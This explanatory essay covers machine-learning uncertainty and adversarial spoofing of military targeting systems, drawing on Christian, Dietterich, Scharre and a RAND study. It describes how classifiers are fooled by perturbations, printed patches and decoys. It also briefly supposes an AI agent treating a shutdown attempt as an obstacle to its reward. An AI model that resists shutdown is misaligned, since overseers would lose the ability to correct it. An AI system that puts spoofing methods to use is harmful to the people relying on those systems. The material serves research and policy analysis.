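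More data doesn't necessarily help. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that as the group gave one type of classifier more training examples, the classifier became very confident that new kinds of objects belonged to the kinds in its training data. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs behaved similarly when the group tested it on images from a computer game.

### Gal's way of measuring doubt

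Christian turns to Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, for a remedy. *Can machine learning ever be taught to reflect the uncertainty* (Noble, 2024), a review of the book, recounts Gal's example of a doctor who uses a model to diagnose cancer and needs to know how certain its prediction is. One answer is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. A user can then draw several sets of weights and see whether the predictions agree. The mathematics is attractive, but for a long time the method required too much computation for practical use.

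Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani found a way that takes less computation. Researchers already used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani left dropout on after training, so a user can run the same picture through the network many times, each time with different parts switched off. As Christian and his interviewer explain in 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an answer that stays the same deserves more trust than one that keeps changing. Christian also describes a medical system, built by a group in Tübingen, that flags eye scans with uncertain results so that a doctor can consult a specialist.

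Dropout measures disagreement between versions of a model, which softmax doesn't. *Neural uncertainty estimation for alignment* notes that this disagreement captures only the uncertainty that comes from knowing too little, which shrinks as the training data grows. The paper distinguishes this from uncertainty that remains even with a perfect model. A beginner's guess about an insect is uncertain in the first way, and a coin toss in the second.

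The method can fail because all the versions may make the same mistake. The 2014 papers contain some evidence on this, although they tested separately trained networks, not dropout. Goodfellow's team combined twelve digit networks and designed adversarial examples against just one of them. The combination still got 87.9% of the examples wrong. Nguyen's team found more disagreement. They bred images against one ImageNet network and gave them to another with the same design but different starting weights. The two networks chose the same label for 64% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. A check for disagreement would have caught many of these images. It would be less useful against someone who knew about it, because breeding against the average of three different networks still produced images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 labels.

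### From doubtful classifiers to cautious machines

Christian argues more broadly that machines should act cautiously when they are unsure, including about what people want. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he explains that an ordinary AI agent pursues a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and cannot represent the possibility that the rule might be wrong. A designer who tries to switch the agent off is then an obstacle to its reward. If the agent instead treats its goal as uncertain, the attempt to switch it off is evidence that it has made a mistake, which gives it a reason to allow the shutdown.

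Doubt about what a picture shows is different from doubt about a goal, and a machine could easily have one without the other. Christian connects them with a principle familiar from medicine and law, that the greater and less reversible an action's consequences, the more certain one should be before taking it.

The two subjects are also connected technically. Inverse reward design, one of Christian's favourite examples, treats a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In other situations, the machine should check before acting, so it has to detect when a situation is new, which is Dietterich's problem again. This supports Christian's decision to treat the two subjects together, but it also means that the proposal has the same weakness as the classifiers. If a machine checks with a human only when its confidence drops below 90%, it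 won't check when it labels static with 99.99% confidence.

Christian's example of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road points to a different failure. The car's software kept switching between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", recalculating her likely path each time. Christian argues that the changing guesses were themselves a reason to brake. That seems right, but it makes the crash a poor example of overconfidence. The software's uncertainty was visible, but its designers had not made it slow the car in response.

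Caution can also be dangerous. In Kumar's interview, Dietterich says that braking for an unidentified object may cause a crash if the object is a blanket of snow on an icy road. Christian says that a car on autopilot would probably be right to ignore its off switch if the driver knocked it with an elbow. He calls the balance a tightrope and says that researchers still have only rudimentary models of how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

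### Do current models know what they don't know?

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as an open research problem. For image classifiers, the most detailed progress report is a lecture by Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*. He scores each method by the chance that it rates a random picture of a new kind as stranger than a random picture of a familiar kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of small photographs, softmax confidence scored 0.67 and the largest raw score before softmax scored 0.72. Two standard methods that measure how far a picture lies from the training examples scored 0.51 and 0.44. Across several tests, the raw-score method ranged from 0.73 to 0.91.

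That is useful but far from reliable. Dietterich's explanation is that the networks seem to detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An elephant with wings still has all the features of an ordinary elephant, so the network still labels it "elephant". If he is right, the method should do badly on Nguyen's patterned images, which are full of the features the networks associate with a label. Dietterich expects large models trained on very broad data to help, because they can represent many more kinds of object.

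The leading language models of 2026 differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that allows a model to decline. The firm reports wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. It put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

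This rate records whether a model chose to answer, not the softmax probability it gave the answer, and a model can guess while saying that it is unsure. The rate also differs from the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. In an invented example, a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest gets about 12% of all questions wrong, while one that knows 30% and guesses on only 20% of the rest gets 14% wrong. The questions are ordinary, so a low rate shows that a model often recognizes the limits of its knowledge, but not that it would do so under attack.

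## Spoofed targeting in Scharre's Army of None and Four Battlegrounds

In war, the enemy has every reason to try to fool a classifier, whereas nobody designed the twigs in Dietterich's insect samples to do so. Such deception is a central worry in Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book about weapons that choose their own targets. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Like Christian's chapter on uncertainty, his book opens with Petrov, and Scharre mentions that the Soviet satellite system had reported the missile strike at its highest confidence level. Scharre mainly wants a person to be able to overrule the machine, while Christian wants machines that can recognize when they are uncertain.

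### The case against autonomous targeting

Chapter 11, "Black Box", starts with the problem of testing a system that learns from data. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked Scharre how anyone could do it, and had no answer himself. Engineers can see that such a system gives a wrong label, but they often can't tell why or when it will happen again. Scharre illustrates this with the fooling images. A network that labels abstract shapes as a starfish makes a mistake no person would make, so the people who rely on it can't reliably predict when it will fail.

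Scharre then considers how an enemy could exploit this weakness. Drawing on the linear explanation, he argues that it comes from the basic structure of neural networks and affects nearly all of them, so an attacker can fool a network without knowing how it is built. The attacker can also hide the misleading pattern in an ordinary-looking picture. Scharre calls this spoofing, which means feeding a machine false data to manipulate what it does. He concludes that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to use the neural networks of the time for autonomous targeting, because an enemy could draw a weapon onto false targets or conceal real ones, and nobody would notice "until things start blowing up".

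The panda doesn't appear in the chapter's text or captions. Scharre instead uses Nguyen's fooling images and Szegedy's images misclassified as ostriches, each of which supports only half of his argument. Networks classify the fooling images with high confidence, but a guard would notice a sheet of static. Szegedy's changes are invisible, but his team gave no confidence figures for those images. The panda would have illustrated both high confidence and an invisible change.

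Scharre's main source is Jeff Clune, a co-author of the fooling-image paper who was then at the University of Wyoming. Clune says the discovery was an accident. His team wanted an artificial artist that could capture the essence of, say, a baseball in a new image, but it produced "completely unrecognizable garbage". Other networks also identified these images as objects, and Clune describes a "huge, weird, alien world of imagery" that AIs all agree on. That overstates his team's results, in which two networks of the same design were rarely both nearly certain of the same label.

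Clune describes a hidden attack in which a pattern is concealed in the mottled gray of an athletic shirt. The pattern would cause a security camera to misidentify the wearer as someone allowed to enter, while human guards would notice nothing odd. The example is hypothetical, and the ostrich pictures don't show that it would work. Szegedy's team edited image files directly, whereas a camera would have to film a shirt that creases and moves in changing light.

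Clune also told Scharre that training a network to reject fooling images doesn't work, and compared it to an infinite game of whack-a-mole. His team's experiments with digits support him, but the same training worked much better on photographs. Adversarial training has since made real progress against small perturbations, although the best defended classifiers still make many mistakes under attack. Scharre's statement that nobody had a solution was fair in 2018 and is still mostly fair.

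Scharre found support in a 2017 study by JASON, a group of scientists the Defense Department had asked to examine AI. They argued that a network with millions or billions of learned parameters is too complex for anyone to know how it will respond to every possible input. They were more guarded than Scharre, describing the difficulty of verifying such systems as a potential roadblock to military use.

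Scharre thinks much of the danger comes from removing people who could step in. An enemy who finds a flaw can keep exploiting it until a person notices, because the machine can't adapt by itself. Every weapon of the same type will have the same flaw, while two soldiers in the same situation might judge it differently. Scharre therefore thinks the important question is how much damage a weapon could do before someone can stop it, not whether it makes fewer mistakes than a person. That question would matter even if adversarial examples didn't exist, since a faulty sensor could cause the same chain of errors.

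### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Scharre's next book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), describes a much simpler way to fool a machine. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing software to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. A group of Marines walked around in front of the sensor for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they played a game that any Marine could win by touching the sensor undetected.

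All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, recalled hearing them giggle the whole way. Another walked towards the sensor using a stripped fir tree as cover.

The Marines changed what the camera saw in ways that any person would have noticed. They needed neither access to the software nor a calculated perturbation like the one added to the panda image. The software had been trained to recognize people walking, but its training data included no one somersaulting. Scharre calls this distributional shift, in which a system trained on one kind of data has to interpret another.

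The remedies differ as well. Adversarial training assumes limits on how much an input changes, and hiding in a cardboard box far exceeds them. Training on footage of somersaults might have helped the system detect the first two Marines, but probably not the pair in the box. The story also isn't evidence of overconfidence, because the sensor missed the people rather than classifying them as something else with 99% confidence.

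This evidence of brittleness comes from one informal test of a system still in development, and the account doesn't include how often the sensor detected people who simply walked up to it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do by 2023. But he expects that there will always be edge cases like these, and that they matter more to a military than to most users because its opponents keep looking for them.

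Distributional shift can also happen without an opponent. Cochrane's reading notes, *Power in the Age of AI*, quote Scharre's example of software that predicts when an aircraft will need maintenance. The software won't work on a different aircraft, and it may not work on the same one in a desert, where sand can clog the parts.

The conclusions of *Four Battlegrounds* are more balanced than the verdict in *Army of None*. In his review of the book, *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot* (Hoffman, 2023), Frank Hoffman quotes Scharre's warning that the United States could lose its military dominance to China if it adopts AI too slowly, but he finds the opposite warning clearer, that fear of falling behind shouldn't make the military accept less reliable systems. Scharre expects the most effective forces to be those that best combine human and machine decisions.

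In *Hyperwar* (2023), an excerpt from the book, Scharre also predicts that AI's ability to process large amounts of information will make it harder for armies to hide, so camouflage, deception and decoys will become more important. The box and the fir tree fit this prediction better than an invisible pattern does.

### Could an enemy spoof a real targeting system?

Some adversarial examples work outside an image file. The best known is a turtle that Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed with a pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle. According to *The race to robustness* (2023), this worked from any viewing angle. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes how researchers at the Chinese company Tencent slightly altered the lane markings on a road, which led a Tesla's software to drive over them. Harvard's Belfer Center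 attributes such attacks to limitations inherent in current AI methods. If that is right, careful engineering won't be enough to prevent the attacks.

The most detailed test of the military case is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organization RAND. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable asset from US surveillance. The surveillance system combined cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and people checked whatever the software detected. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies.

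To change pixel values directly, as in the panda image, an enemy would have to break into the computer network that carries the pictures. An enemy with that access could launch more destructive attacks. Without it, the enemy has to change something physical, such as the paint on a vehicle.

Keeping the model secret turned out to help only a little. Zhang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, the technique behind the panda, on a small CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. They varied what the attacker knew:

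| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who had to guess the design and collect new training data did almost as much damage as one who had stolen the whole model. This supports Scharre's claim that an enemy needn't know a network's structure, although the classifier was small and not very accurate, and the team warns that results will vary from case to case. One possible defence, keeping spare models in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use, backfired because each model had only a third of the training data. Their accuracy under attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

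The attack was much harder outdoors. The team attached printed patterns to a Jeep, filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet and ran the video through three detection models. The attacker had complete knowledge of all three. Digitally adding patterns to the images reduced detection to nearly zero. The printed patterns caused some errors at low altitude, such as splitting the Jeep into two objects, but they stopped working above about 100 feet, where they no longer showed up clearly on camera. The team had designed one pattern to withstand changes in scale, using work from the turtle paper, but resisting a change of angle was evidently not enough when the target was small and far below.

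Surveillance aircraft may operate from much farther away, up to 250 kilometres in Zhang and colleagues' example. The team estimates that the patterns would then have to be at least the size of football fields, which rules out hiding anything that moves.

The models also made mistakes when nobody was trying to fool them. With no pattern on the Jeep, one model often mistook it for a building. The team had expected trouble because two of the three models weren't designed for desert conditions. These mistakes are much more like what happened with the Marines than like the panda example.

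The study's team calculates that even if a pattern worked 99% of the time, the software would still correctly identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. Video at 30 frames a second would give that figure if the pattern had a separate 1% chance of failing in each frame. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between correct detections could be much longer.

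Using several kinds of sensor makes hiding harder still, since a printed pattern that confuses a camera may not affect radar. In simulated radar images, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles lowered the software's detection score from 57% to 32%. Retraining raised it to 56%, and the bright spots created by the reflectors would attract attention anyway. An enemy with the right transmitter might instead be able to add false information to a radar image that misleads analysts as well as software. Zhang and colleagues see no reason for such an enemy to use a signal that fools only the AI. Likewise, they argue that there are often cheaper and more effective methods of concealment that don't target the AI.

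*Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) treats traditional camouflage as impractical for aircraft and proposes patches in colours that people would hardly notice. In *Adversarial AI* (2023), an article for the Alan Turing Institute, Hinton, a serving British artillery officer, objects that most research on adversarial camouflage has used still pictures with the patches pasted on. A sensor flying over a real aircraft would record the patch from many angles. Hinton concludes that adversarial attacks are better suited to disguising things that stay still.

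Hinton's article isn't independent support for RAND, however, because it repeats both the football fields and the 3.3 seconds. He also presents the 3.3 seconds as an experimental result, when Zhang and colleagues had calculated it for a tactic they considered infeasible.

The RAND study also does not address much of Scharre's concern. It covers hiding but not decoys, which an enemy could use to draw fire onto the wrong target. A turtle that a classifier labels a rifle is closer to a decoy. In the study's scenario, people check each detection, while Scharre's verdict is about weapons that act without such a check. The team says updating a model against a known attack is often trivial, but someone has to spot the attack first, and the team says that may depend on luck and on how often people run spot checks.

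An invisible pattern on a moving vehicle therefore seems to pose little threat to long-range surveillance. These tests don't rule out a visible decoy that misleads an unsupervised weapon at close range.

### Targeting in current wars

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre was more comfortable with classifiers than he had been in *Army of None*. He called tracking mobile missile launchers a "great potential use case" for them, because people can check a classifier's labels against what is there. They can't do the same for software that estimates whether a surprise nuclear attack has begun, because nobody knows what the data for such an attack would look like. He also thinks AI could become better than people at telling whether someone in a dark alley is holding a rifle or a rake. Deciding whether a person with a rifle is an enemy is much harder, because in some places civilians carry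 rifles to protect themselves from thieves.

This fits awkwardly with his earlier argument, because testing a classifier under normal conditions doesn't show how it will behave under attack. Scharre acknowledges the problem elsewhere in the interview, where he says that even when a system works well in testing, nobody knows what the enemy will do, and enemies may find ways to manipulate the AI that prepares intelligence for commanders.

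Attacks that fool only software also matter less while people still choose the targets. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that most of the tens of thousands of drones on Ukraine's front lines were remotely controlled, and that he expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years. When a person steers a drone by video, an enemy has to fool that person. A perturbation too faint for people to see would not work, but a good dummy vehicle might fool both the pilot and any software helping to identify targets.

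Some camouflage in Ukraine may already be meant to fool software. An online discussion, *Dazzle AI with a fashion statement, and it might see nothing*, links to a France 24 report on zebra-striped camouflage in the war, and one participant connects its return to drones that track targets with AI. This is weak evidence because the stripes are plainly visible, and their use doesn't show that they work or that they are meant to fool software rather than pilots.

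After the conflict with Iran, Scharre (2026) argued that cheap drones and AI are helping smaller states and armed groups compete with the United States. If he is right, US forces will increasingly face such systems as well as use them, and will themselves have reason to look for patterns and decoys that fool enemy systems.
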